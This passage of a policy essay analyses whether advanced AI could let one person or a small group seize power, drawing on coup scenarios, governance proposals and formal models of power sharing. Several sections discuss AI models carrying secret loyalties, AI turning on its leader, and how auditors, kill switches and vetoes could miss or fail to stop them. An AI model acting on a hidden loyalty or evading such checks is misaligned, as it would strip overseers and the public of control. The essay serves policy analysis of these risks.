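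Dickens allows that one-person rule might be avoided in two ways. AI might improve slowly, with control so widely spread at every step that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence might protect democracy and refuse orders to violate people's liberties. He thinks neither would be easy to arrange. Spreading powerful AI widely would let more people misuse it, and an AI that would not let anyone remove its commitment to democracy would also prevent people from correcting a mistake in that commitment.

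Slow progress may also be unlikely. In an interview with ECPS, a centre that studies populism, Davidson gives roughly even odds of an "intelligence explosion" within five years (*Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*). He means a period in which AI compresses decades of technological development into a few years, too fast for political institutions to adapt.

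Dickens calls the likely result a de facto global dictatorship, but his argument doesn't show that one person would rule, because he treats whoever controls the superintelligence as a single actor. The head of the DARPA programme would become dictator only if the system obeyed him over his colleagues, and if it obeyed only a majority of them, the same reasoning would lead to an oligarchy. To conclude that a dictator would emerge instead, Dickens would need Forethought's argument about how one person comes to control the AI alone.

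Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute such predictions in *Liberalism Forever*, arguing that writers who worry about lock-in and similar permanent catastrophes underestimate the institutional dynamics that have helped liberal societies get past earlier predicted crises. That record should make us cautious about declaring democracy finished, but it's weaker evidence about superintelligence, because in all those earlier crises a would-be dictator still needed other people to obey him.

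### Whether anything would stop the plotter

If developers can make AIs loyal to a person, they can very likely make them loyal to the law. Kokotajlo and colleagues raise this as a counterargument to their own fears, and add that AIs could stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. Forethought also recommends training AI to follow the law, but identifies several gaps in this safeguard. Courts, presidents and legislatures may disagree about what the law is. An AI may not know enough to recognise an illegal plan, and some useful steps towards a coup may be legal. If AIs deferred completely to an official committee that interprets the law, the committee could use them to stage a coup.

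Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AIs were secretly loyal to its leader and the other 90% sat out the crisis. In that case, Kokotajlo and colleagues' proposal would depend on a human army strong enough to defeat that 10%. A commenter on Dickens's post argued that even a superintelligence that obeyed the law could manipulate voters into almost any outcome.

The law may also fail to protect partners in a truce. An AI that faithfully followed the law would have no reason to enforce a private pact, and it might help a president dismiss partners he could legally remove.

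Fear of betrayal is a better safeguard, at least for a while. It restrains the less scrupulous plotters that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe. Those who expect one-person rule reply that AI reduces the number of people a plotter has to trust. In the AI Futures Project's story, the executive needs only a few compliant employees, who don't know what he is planning.

He still has to trust the AI. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI serving him and an AI using him for its own ends would look the same from the outside, and hopes this will deter people. It should deter anyone whose share of power is secure, but a partner who expects to lose his share anyway has much less to lose by taking the risk. Forethought thinks a coup could succeed even if the AI later turned on its leader, so the truce would suffer whether or not the AI was loyal.

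Auditors might also discover a hidden loyalty before anyone could use it, especially in an AI that reasons in readable English, and Forethought expects detection methods to improve. But it worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its models and training data. Several projects of similar strength could check each other's systems. In both Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending and Kastner's story, however, the President merges the American projects, citing the need to stay ahead of China, and this removes the independent AIs that could have done the checking.

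Forethought calls the risk of dictatorship alarmingly high but believes that countermeasures, including wider access to the best AI, could make it very low if work on them starts early. An ambitious leader could remove some of these countermeasures, but removing others would require the consent of people with reason to refuse. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would never plan a coup but might take power if it were easy, and modest obstacles could stop them.

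Forethought's broadest reason for hope is that powerful people don't yet know which of them will be in a position to seize control, so each has an interest in preventing any of them from doing so. That interest lasts only while the outcome is uncertain. A partner who learns he is well ahead has less reason to agree to new limits, and he may learn this before the others do.

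## The case that control can be spread across government and among states

A partner who has pulled far ahead has little reason to accept new limits, so people who want power to stay dispersed look for limits that could be set before then. They accept that AI could let one person rule without willing soldiers and officials, but that person would be unstoppable only if opponents had no comparable AI and the ruler's own AI would obey an order to crush them. Governments and companies can still influence both conditions.

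The power to refuse orders could pass from individual people to institutions. Drones can't desert as soldiers can, but a law can require a second commander and a judge to approve a drone's orders, and a contract can let the manufacturer withhold service. Someone plotting to seize power would then have to win over, deceive or defeat several institutions, some with their own AI. Some of these obstacles would be hard to remove. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, as Forethought points out.

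### Vetoes inside one country

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, doubts that existing checks will be enough. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she said that checks and balances had evolved over centuries to work at human speed and might not carry over to vast AI workforces. A parliamentary committee with twenty staff can question a ministry of thousands because both work at human speed, but it couldn't keep up with a ministry that did a year's work overnight.

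She therefore wants the legislature, the courts and investigative journalists to have frontier AI, as well as the executive. Forethought would also give all political parties access to AI that is good at strategy. It would restrict more dangerous capabilities but never leave them to one person or group. It would give auditors and employees the AI that does AI research, and have several government bodies oversee military AI.

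Access of this kind makes existing legal powers usable without adding new ones. For example, a legislature can already refuse to fund a surveillance programme, provided it understands what it is funding. The opposition would need an AI supplier that the government didn't control, because a government that supplied its opponents' AI could weaken the AI or cut off access.

Forethought proposes that armed forces use AI from several independent projects, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not reach every weapon. This makes a country safer only if the loyal systems would resist the disloyal ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a plotter has a 20% chance of corrupting any one supplier's AI, independently of the others. If a single company supplies all the forces, he has a 20% chance of controlling them. If three companies supply a third each, his chance of corrupting all three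 is below 1%, and his chance of corrupting at least two is about 10%. But if the uncorrupted forces would stand aside, as Davidson fears, one disloyal third might be enough, and the plotter's chance of corrupting at least one supplier is about 49%.

Forethought also wants to divide command, so that nobody directs enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials, or several senior officers would have to approve them, possibly with a judge able to veto them. These people could refuse to carry out a coup, as ordinary soldiers used to be able to, but a plotter would have far fewer people to bribe or threaten.

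Training AI to follow the law would give every copy of a model something like a soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders. Inserting a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal, so Forethought would add a separate rule against helping anyone do it. Forethought would also have AI systems alert independent outsiders if somebody asked for help with a coup.

Contracts could let the company and the government each veto especially dangerous uses. A president then couldn't quietly order the company to remove the rule about obeying the law. But if the head of the company were the plotter, he could use his veto to disarm the government, and a president with emergency powers over industry might ignore the contract.

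Publishing an AI's model specification would let people see whose orders it is meant to obey before it controls military forces. For military systems and AI research, Forethought proposes showing the full text to several independent groups, including legislators from all major parties, and giving the public a redacted version. Companies would also report how well their models followed the specification. Publication can't stop an abuse of power by itself, but if a specification put the president above the law, people able to intervene could find out in time to act.

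Outside auditors would look for loyalties that the specification didn't mention. Forethought says they need access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the code that produced them, where the techniques for inserting a loyalty may be much easier to spot. The company could then compute a digital fingerprint from the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and store the fingerprint in several safe places. A matching fingerprint would show that nobody had altered the model since the audit, but not that the auditors had found every hidden loyalty. An audit gives somebody a veto only if a law or contract forbids using a model that fails it.

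Hadshar thinks measures against particular kinds of power grab are useful but narrow, and that they might only change who is most likely to succeed. For instance, if audits stopped company heads from inserting loyalties into AI systems, a president who could openly demand loyal AI might be left without rivals.

She also describes a scenario in which all the formal vetoes survive but no longer matter. Elections continue, but biased AI systems run by technology companies help parties choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever promises the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. She therefore currently favours tools that help the public understand events, such as AI fact-checkers and forecasters, and openness about what companies and governments can do and what deals they have made.

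### Whether legislatures could keep up

A legislature may need months to pass a law, while a fast-improving AI could change the balance of power in weeks. Hadshar takes this objection seriously and adds that war or unemployment could distract politicians, and that members of today's elite might grow so rich from AI that they stop resisting.

But slowness hurts a legislature only when it has to act first. If the executive may deploy an AI-run police force unless the legislature objects, delay helps the executive. Requiring the legislature's approval beforehand would reverse this, because the executive would have to wait for its consent. Forethought suggests that regulation could require approval before certain dangerous developments and deployments. The legislature could pass such a law slowly, years before it was needed, and then block a deployment by withholding consent.

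This answer would hold up some useful work, and Forethought warns that burdensome rules are easier for an ambitious leader to abolish. He could argue that a foreign rival wasn't waiting for its parliament's approval. Legislators could reduce the delay by using AI to study his requests, but they would find it easier to insist on their veto if the rival had agreed to slow down too.

### Whether a government takeover would make things worse

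A government might respond to dangerous companies by merging them into one national project. Forethought advises against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Outsiders would understand the project's technology too poorly to audit it, and the project's own audits might rely on disloyal AIs. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models. The army and the civil service would also depend on a single supplier, so a hidden loyalty in its AIs could affect both.

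In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI under a new agency that only he can fully access. AI-designed campaigns win his party landslide victories. He prosecutes opponents selectively, and his AI carries out a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency rule. Eventually he dissolves the legislature without meaningful opposition.

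Forethought accepts that a merger could also help by ending a reckless race and making models harder to steal. If it happened, Forethought would prefer a partnership with companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the project. So the objection applies mainly to a project that answers to the executive alone. A president is most likely to create that kind of project in an emergency, so Forethought wants oversight plans ready beforehand.

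### If the first project came to govern the world

Even perfect checks on power inside the leading country might not protect people in other countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note published as work in progress, explains how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it.

The project's governing board is the obvious choice to decide what the AI's specification says, settle unclear cases and approve changes. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might gain enough of an advantage to dominate every other country. It might disarm their forces without bloodshed, or stop them from building their own superintelligence. It could also give power back, but only if the board chose to.

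Forethought doesn't call this outcome likely. Whether it happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project needs outsiders. A private company is the least likely to end up governing, because its own government could seize it first. A national project would face threats from other countries, which might go to war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A coalition would be harder to threaten, since it could include the whole chip supply chain. So even if an alliance kept its own members in check, the rest of the world might have less power to restrain it.

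The note still concludes, tentatively, that the possibility strengthens the case for a project run by several democratic governments. If one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The governments would set temporary rules and later renegotiate them with AI's help. Each would have a fixed share of the votes, because AGI might let a country win any vote based on population by multiplying its own, perhaps with digital citizens.

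The most controversial step is leaving most of humanity out. Forethought reasons that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one. This makes sense if the aim is to include a wide range of moral views, but it will not persuade the billions left out, who have as much to fear from bad rule as those included. Forethought proposes offering these people benefits and believable assurances about their countries' sovereignty, but weaker countries would have trouble enforcing those assurances.

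### Intelsat and its voting rules

Governments have shared control of a strategic technology before. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

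Its first voting rules gave the United States a majority of the votes but not complete control. Votes were allocated by use of the system, which initially gave the Americans 60.1%. That share could fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without American consent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required another 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the Americans needed at least some European support for these decisions.

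If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply the necessary votes without any European country, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for good. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. It kept the promise and gave up power. Under the agreement that took effect in 1973, its votes could not exceed 40%. But it had expected its technological lead to shrink anyway. A country whose lead in AI was growing would be in General A's position, and Forethought notes that it might be less willing to make such a trade.

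Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Forethought hopes this would make the plan acceptable to Washington and keep the project from stalling.

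Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include the basic content of the model specification, the release of model weights, and deployment. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could block a change in whom the AI obeyed. The founders would together hold 67% of the votes, so if united they could outvote all later members.

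Because a majority shareholder with an army might ignore the rules, the proposal adds physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards would be weaker once the model was running, because the country hosting it might copy the decrypted weights or disable the switches.

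All members would have to stop training frontier models outside the project, so the plan would create the single project that Forethought warns about in its report on coups. Forethought lists the concentration of power among its main hesitations, but tentatively prefers the plan to the feasible alternatives. It expects the governments in the coalition to insist on checks because each would fear the others.

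Weighted voting also has a mixed record. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, it makes powerful states more willing to join but is associated with lower compliance and a higher risk that those states will exploit weaker members. The United States seems unlikely to join. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reports. But allies that make essential chip equipment could threaten to withhold it, and Forethought thinks such threats would become more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was near.

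### Letting several states stop a project

A more forceful design relies on several states being able to shut down a dangerous project. It extends mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rival powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could dominate them. In the extended version, states would put most advanced computing power into a few monitored sites. An international body would develop the strongest AI there and let members use it for approved purposes. If a state broke the rules, the body could first restrict that state's access to the best models and eventually cut off its computing power.

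The members could also restrain the institution itself. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off the computing clusters remotely. As a last resort, a state could destroy a site with conventional missiles, which is why the sites would be far from cities. With these measures in place, a majority that had captured the institution could not protect a dangerous project from everyone else.

Under Intelsat's rules, by contrast, the other members could refuse to approve an American proposal but had no agreed way to shut the system down. A shutdown power is more useful than a veto against a member that no longer respects votes. But once national economies ran on the shared computers, a bloc with 30% of the members could blackmail the others by threatening a shutdown.

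The threat of missiles may be even harder to manage. A government could mistake a permitted experiment for a bid for domination, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centre could lead to nuclear war. Countries without long-range weapons would have only their votes. The body would also start with strong executive powers to let it act quickly, so members would have to trust it most before they had tested their means of stopping it.

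### A verified slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the Oversight Committee scenario, published a plan called *AI 2040*. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would work towards superintelligence slowly and in the open, and reach it in 2040. The plan is also written as a scenario, in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

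Under the plan described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, governments would prohibit the very fast progress that could come from AI doing its own research. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods, though those that serve customers would stay private. The plan would allow several companies in several countries to reach similar levels of capability.

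A truce is fragile because one partner could secretly pull ahead. Open research would reveal such a lead, and slower progress would give the others time to respond. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

The same openness would expose companies' trade secrets. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI systems, agrees that it would make secret loyalties much harder to insert. But the writer argues that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable knowledge, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The writer expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

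Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan contains no decision procedures. This is a serious gap in an agreement between rivals, because inspectors may find a suspicious data centre, but somebody has to decide whether it breaks the deal and what happens next. Intelsat's members, by contrast, knew how many votes each decision needed. If Washington and Beijing had to agree on every violation, each could block a finding against itself, but if either could decide alone, a false accusation might end the deal.

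Semafor reports criticism from accelerationists, who want faster AI development and reject the premise that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The planners told Axios they knew how unfavourable the politics were, with a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Their plan would also leave a domestic problem, because two governments could keep their promises to each other while a leader in one of them used permitted AI against his own legislature.

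### What exists in 2026

These proposals go far beyond what American companies and their government have agreed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord has four layers, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. The company will also work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

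Outsiders can therefore inspect a company, but only its own board has a formal role in making it act. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. None of the four layers lets a legislature, a court or a rival company block a model.

The accord also has a different purpose from the safeguards against coups. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and aims to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended". A secretly loyal model would behave as the person who corrupted it intended. Auditors could look for hidden loyalties under the accord's broad reference to alignment, but the quoted commitments don't require them to.

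The government has its own framework for reviewing frontier models, but Congress and the public have had trouble seeing it. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to release it, arguing that Congress needed full access while writing AI legislation and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. Without that access, an executive that inspects the companies learns things that the institutions meant to check it don't know.

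State governments are a more independent check, because a president can't repeal their laws by executive order. The federal government has tried to limit them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from the costs of varying state laws. Common Dreams reports that the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, and that a House member later introduced a bill for a temporary ban. The states kept their power in the 2025 vote because the Senate already had the power to block the ban.

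The Western Journal reports that the accord's signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could make the audits compulsory and let a regulator or court stop a company from using a model that failed its audit. A president could not then remove the requirement alone, as long as the courts could still make him obey the law.

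## Can partners in power bind one another? What the models show

A law can bind a president only if he still has to obey the courts. Partners who jointly controlled the strongest AI might not answer to any court. Their agreement would then depend on their ability to punish any partner who cheated. People who expect a durable oligarchy think the threat of punishment could last, while those who expect a dictatorship think one partner would grow too strong to punish, perhaps before the others noticed.

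Political scientists have studied the same problem with formal models, simplified games in which each player does what serves him best given what he expects the others to do. They built these models to explain juntas, ruling parties and wars, so applying the results to AI is an inference. The assumptions that matter most here are how fast strength can shift between partners, how much partners can hide from each other, and how many other people a ruler needs.

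In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of this research, Egorov and Sonin (2026) begin by observing that no dictator rules alone. They add that in many nondemocratic regimes several factions share power because none can defeat the others. Shared rule is therefore fairly common, and the models deal with what sustains or ends it.

### How a leader outgrows his allies

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a leader who can use his position to take power from the allies he governs with. The allies can try to deter him by threatening a coup. According to *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016), he may succeed anyway because he can't make a binding promise to stop and his allies have imperfect information about what he is doing.

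Suppose a leader puts a friend in charge of the secret police. The friend may simply be the best candidate, or the appointment may be the first step towards arresting the leader's other allies. Those allies can rebel, risking their lives over what may be a misunderstanding, or they can do nothing and, if their suspicion is right, face a stronger leader the next time they have to decide.

Svolik distinguishes two regimes that can result. In a contested dictatorship, the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the leader, so he has to share power with them. In an established dictatorship, he has so much power that the threat is no longer credible. Under this report's definitions, a contested dictatorship is closer to an oligarchy, and only an established one is a dictatorship.

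An invented example shows how the first can turn into the second. The allies receive 50 while the leader shares power, and expect only 20 if he is usurping it. A successful coup would restore their 50, and a failed one would leave them with nothing, so a coup with a 70% chance of success is worth 35. That is better than 20 but worse than the 50 they would keep if he were not usurping power, so they should rebel only if they think he more likely is than isn't.

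If he gets away with one grab and a coup's chance of success falls to 60%, the allies should rebel only if they are more than two-thirds sure of his guilt. After a second grab the chance is 50%, and they need to be more than five-sixths sure. After a third it is 40%, and a coup is worth 20, no more than submission, so they have no reason to rebel even with proof of his guilt.

The allies in this example never make an obvious mistake. They wait for better evidence each time, but by the time they have it, they can no longer act on it. A leader who understood this would take several small, ambiguous steps rather than one bold one.

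AI could speed up the process by making each step larger. Replacing the officers of one army with loyal AI might take the allies' chances from 70% to below 40% at once. AI could also make the signs harder to read, since its loyalties might be secret. Shared logs of how everyone uses the models would make them easier to read, so the allies could act on good evidence while a coup was still possible.

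### What a council adds, and when it stops helping

Many authoritarian rulers set up councils, parties and legislatures that seem to limit their own power. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that these bodies can benefit the ruler too, because they let him prove that he is keeping his side of a power-sharing deal.

In their model, a ruler promises his allies a share of the government's income. Income is high in good years and zero in a crisis, but only the ruler sees the accounts. When he tells his allies there is nothing to share, they can't tell whether he is lying. They can punish him only by joining a challenger, so they have to consider rebelling whenever he claims a crisis, even when he is telling the truth.

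Suppose a good year yields 100, of which the allies are due 40, and six years in ten are good. The ruler values next year's income at three-quarters of this year's, and a rebellion by unpaid allies has an even chance of success. If the allies had a council that could check the accounts, an honest ruler would face no rebellions, and his future in office would be worth 108 to him under Boix and Svolik's equations. Cheating would gain him 40 now but give him an even chance of losing the 108, an expected loss of 54, so he would pay the allies.

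Without the council, he would face a possible rebellion in every bad year, even if he were honest, which would reduce the value of his future to 67.5. He would then expect to lose only about 34 by cheating, so he would take the 40. The council has no soldiers, but it changes his behaviour by making office worth more to a ruler who keeps his word.

But if the chance of a successful rebellion falls from 50% to 30%, he stands to lose only about 32 by cheating, even with the council, so he cheats. Information therefore helps the allies only if a rebellion is likely enough to succeed.

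The threat is more credible when the ruler needs more allies. Suppose that governing takes 60% of the power in a country and the ruler has 20%. He needs allies with another 40%, which leaves 40% outside the government. A challenger who brought in all the outsiders would still need half of the allies. If the ruler's share rises to 30%, he needs fewer allies, and the challenger has to persuade two-thirds of them. At 40%, every ally would have to defect, and above that nobody could form a government without him.

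Each ally also has to guess what the others will do, and each separately hears a slightly different version of the challenger's offer. Boix and Svolik show that an ally who is exactly undecided will think a rebellion has an even chance of succeeding if it needs half the allies, and a one-in-three chance if it needs two-thirds. If the ruler pays him 10 and would punish a failed rebel with a loss of 20, the challenger must offer more than 15 when half the allies are needed and more than 30 when all of them are. Harsher punishment raises the amount the challenger must offer in the same way as better pay, so a ruler can substitute one for the other.

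The history of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's highest committee, fits the model. Boix and Svolik write that it generally followed its rules until the purges of 1936–38, when Stalin became too strong for his colleagues to unseat. The formal rules hardly changed, but he began making decisions with a few people he chose, often late at night and without any record. As his health declined and he spent more time away from Moscow, the others began meeting regularly without him, with a fixed membership and agendas. They held 39 formal meetings in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952.

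Boix and Svolik also look at data on legislatures in many dictatorships. They use the end of the Cold War and a country's dependence on a few exports as stand-ins for shifts in the ruler's strength. Both affect whether legislatures exist, in the directions the model predicts. This evidence is indirect, since either might affect legislatures for reasons unrelated to the ruler's strength.

AI could make a council much better at catching a cheat, because it could read every account and order. But AI soldiers and police would add to the ruler's own share of power and could make failed rebels easier to punish. In this model, losing a credible threat of rebellion matters more than any improvement in monitoring, because even a perfect record can't restrain a ruler whose allies have no chance of removing him. The fictional Oversight Committee would therefore need a way to enforce its rules, such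 as AIs that stopped obeying a member who broke them.

### Which groups would hold together

In the models so far, one player is the leader and the rest are his allies. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, study what happens when any group of partners can turn on the others. In their model nobody can make a binding promise, so each partner has to consider who might turn on him later.

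Gehlbach and colleagues summarise the rules. Each partner has some strength, and a group can expel everyone else if its combined strength is greater than theirs. The partners who remain at the end divide the spoils in proportion to their strength. A coalition is stable unless it contains a smaller stable group that is strong enough to expel the rest and whose members would all gain by doing so.

Two partners almost never form a stable coalition, because the stronger one expels the other unless they are exactly equal. Three can do better. The following strengths are invented and the results come from applying the rules:

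- With strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two partners could expel the third. But the weaker of the two would then be alone with someone stronger, who would expel him. He refuses to join, so all three stay.
- If the strongest partner grows from 5 to 8, he outweighs the other two, who have 7 between them, and rules alone.
- If a newcomer with a strength of 2 joins the original three, the three weakest expel the strongest. They have 9 against his 5. They can also rely on each other afterwards, because the partner with 4 can't overpower the other two, who together have 5.

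In the last case, other trios would also be stable, but the three weakest prefer to ally with each other. The partner with a strength of 3 would receive a third of the spoils alongside 2 and 4, but only a quarter alongside 4 and 5. The strongest member of a group can therefore be in danger if he isn't strong enough to rule alone. Gehlbach and colleagues note that Acemoglu and colleagues suggest something similar happened to the Soviet security chief Lavrentii Beria after Stalin's death.

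Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. This suggests that a truce between two AI companies would be more fragile than one among three, even if the two trusted each other more at the start.

The model also gives some reason to doubt that one purge of a committee must lead to another. If ten members had almost equal strength, six of them could expel the other four. But the six would not be stable, since the three slightly stronger members could then expel the other three. Members who foresaw this would refuse to join the six. Seven could expel three and then stop. Any group within the seven strong enough to expel the others would itself be unstable, so members who think ahead would refuse to join it for fear of being expelled next.

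That protection depends on everyone knowing how strong the others are, and with AI they might not. The partner with 5 could have a secret AI model that raised his strength to 8. AI could also let strength grow quickly, so a stable trio might not last long. And a partner with AI forces would need fewer human supporters, which in this model is equivalent to being stronger. All three changes favour dictatorship if only one partner benefits from them. If all the partners doubled their strength at once, their coalition would remain as stable as before.

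Expulsion could also upset the balance. The model doesn't specify who takes over an expelled partner's resources. If the partner with 4 seized all the computing power of the expelled partner with 5, he would have 9 against his two remaining allies' combined 5. Those allies would have good reason to insist on dividing or destroying the hardware before expelling the strongest partner, and to keep him if they couldn't.

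Foreseeable growth creates a different danger. Suppose everyone can see that the strongest partner's power will soon rise from 5 to 8. The weakest partner used to refuse to plot against him, because success would leave the weakest alone with the middle partner, who has power 4. Now the weakest will lose his place whatever he does, so he no longer has a reason to refuse, and the middle partner has a strong reason to strike while the two of them can still win.

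### When strength shifts too fast

General B was in the same position when he attacked General A before A's recruits arrived. But a foreseeable shift in power doesn't always cause a war, because the side that is growing stronger can sometimes compensate the other for accepting it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power explain three apparently different kinds of conflict: preventive wars, attacks to gain the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that will affect future strength, such as strategic territory.

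A later chapter, Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, gives a condition under which no peaceful division can survive. Let *T* be the total value of what two sides have to divide. Let *A* and *B* be what each could expect from fighting today, and *A′* what the rising side could expect from fighting next year, discounted to its value today. Peace must fail at some point if

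*A′* − *A* > *T* − (*A* + *B*).

The left-hand side is the rising side's gain in strength. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two would save by not fighting. Rearranging gives *T* − *A′* < *B*. This means that if the rising side takes everything it will be able to get by force next year, the other side is left with less than it could win by fighting now.

Suppose the generals' country yields 5 a year indefinitely, and both generals value next year's income at 95% of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 100 today, and war at even odds is still worth 40 to each, so the surplus from peace is 20. By next year, when A's odds reach 80%, war will be worth 64 to him, or 60.8 today. That is 20.8 more than war is worth to him now, which exceeds the surplus, so B attacks. Even if A gave B all of this year's income, B could count on at most 39.2 from peace, compared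 with 40 from war.

If the same change takes two years, with A's odds of winning a war rising first to 65% and then to 80%, A can give B the whole income of both years and afterwards everything above what A could win in a war. Peace is then worth about 42 to B, so he has no reason to attack. After a year, war would be worth only 28 to him, while peace would still be worth about 39. Both sides expect A to end up just as strong as in the faster case, but the slower rise gives A time to compensate B.

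This is the models' most direct support for plans to slow AI down. It also shows that a truce is in danger when one partner's AI improves much faster than the other's, for example because it has begun to do most of his research. Two partners whose systems improve equally fast remain evenly matched, so fast progress alone doesn't endanger a truce.

Powell doubts that real shifts are often large enough to satisfy the condition, because a side that is falling behind can usually make up part of the difference by spending more on weapons. He also notes that models like his are too general for anyone to fill in realistic numbers. AI could make such large shifts more common, because a partner might fall far behind before he could build new data centres. But a partner who could buy or steal a copy of the leading model might catch up overnight.

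An advantage from surprise has the same effect as a fast shift in power. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain Powell's reasoning, a side that holds back passes the advantage to an opponent who may strike first. In the earlier example of a surprise attack with a 65% chance of success, moving first was worth 52 to each partner, and no division of 100 gives both 52. AI that made attacks quicker or harder to detect could put partners in this position even if nobody's long-term strength was changing.

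Powell's argument suggests one remedy, which is for the rising side to give away something now that it can't take back later. Income already paid may qualify, and so may a copy of a model's weights. But a powerful model would also give the partner who receives it the means to attack.

### Sharing power can arm a rival

Paine (2024) points out in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* that a rival who gets a ministry or keeps his troops becomes better able to overthrow the ruler. Many earlier models leave out this effect and assume that sharing power only makes the ruler's promises more believable.

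His example is Chad, where a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties and called for their forces to merge. Before they did, the defence minister used his troops to attack the government, and by 1982 he had won.

The ruler in Paine's model faces an opposition that is sometimes strong enough to revolt. He can make temporary payments, but he will have no reason to continue them when the opposition is weak again. He can also share power permanently, which guarantees the opposition a minimum income and raises its chance of winning a future revolt. A peaceful agreement is possible only if the opposition can credibly threaten revolt, accepts what the ruler can offer, and receives no more power than he is willing to give.

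Suppose a revolt would destroy 20 of 100 and currently has a 40% chance of success. If the ruler fights it, he has a 60% chance of keeping the remaining 80, so he can expect 48. If sharing power raised the opposition's chance to 60%, it could demand 48 and leave him 52, so he would share. If sharing raised the chance to 70%, the opposition could demand 56 and leave him 44, so he would rather fight now, while he is stronger. Both sides would be better off if the opposition could make a binding promise not to use its new strength, but it can't, so the commitment problem now affects the people receiving power as well as the ruler.

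Paine identifies another source of conflict, the ruler's incentive to delay sharing power. A power-sharing deal would make the opposition stronger, so it may accept a temporary payment today in the hope of a deal later. The ruler therefore delays, sometimes for so long that he provokes a revolt.

But giving partners some strength can protect an agreement. Rulers often dismiss the ministers or close the parliaments they have agreed to work with. A partner with his own forces is harder to cheat, so transferring power to him can make the deal self-enforcing. The effect depends on whether the transferred power is more useful for defence or for attack.

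This distinction is useful when considering how to divide control of AI. A full copy of the best model, or command of half the drones, helps a partner defend himself but also lets him attack. Requiring his signature on changes to the model specification lets him block an order without giving him any forces of his own. Paine's model suggests that rulers would resist sharing models or drones more than sharing a veto. But the veto protects a partner only while the AI, or the people who run it, treat it as binding. If AI favours attack, as a fast and secret cyber weapon might, sharing the weapons themselves becomes riskier, and fewer rulers will agree to it.

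### Divided allies and reluctant ones

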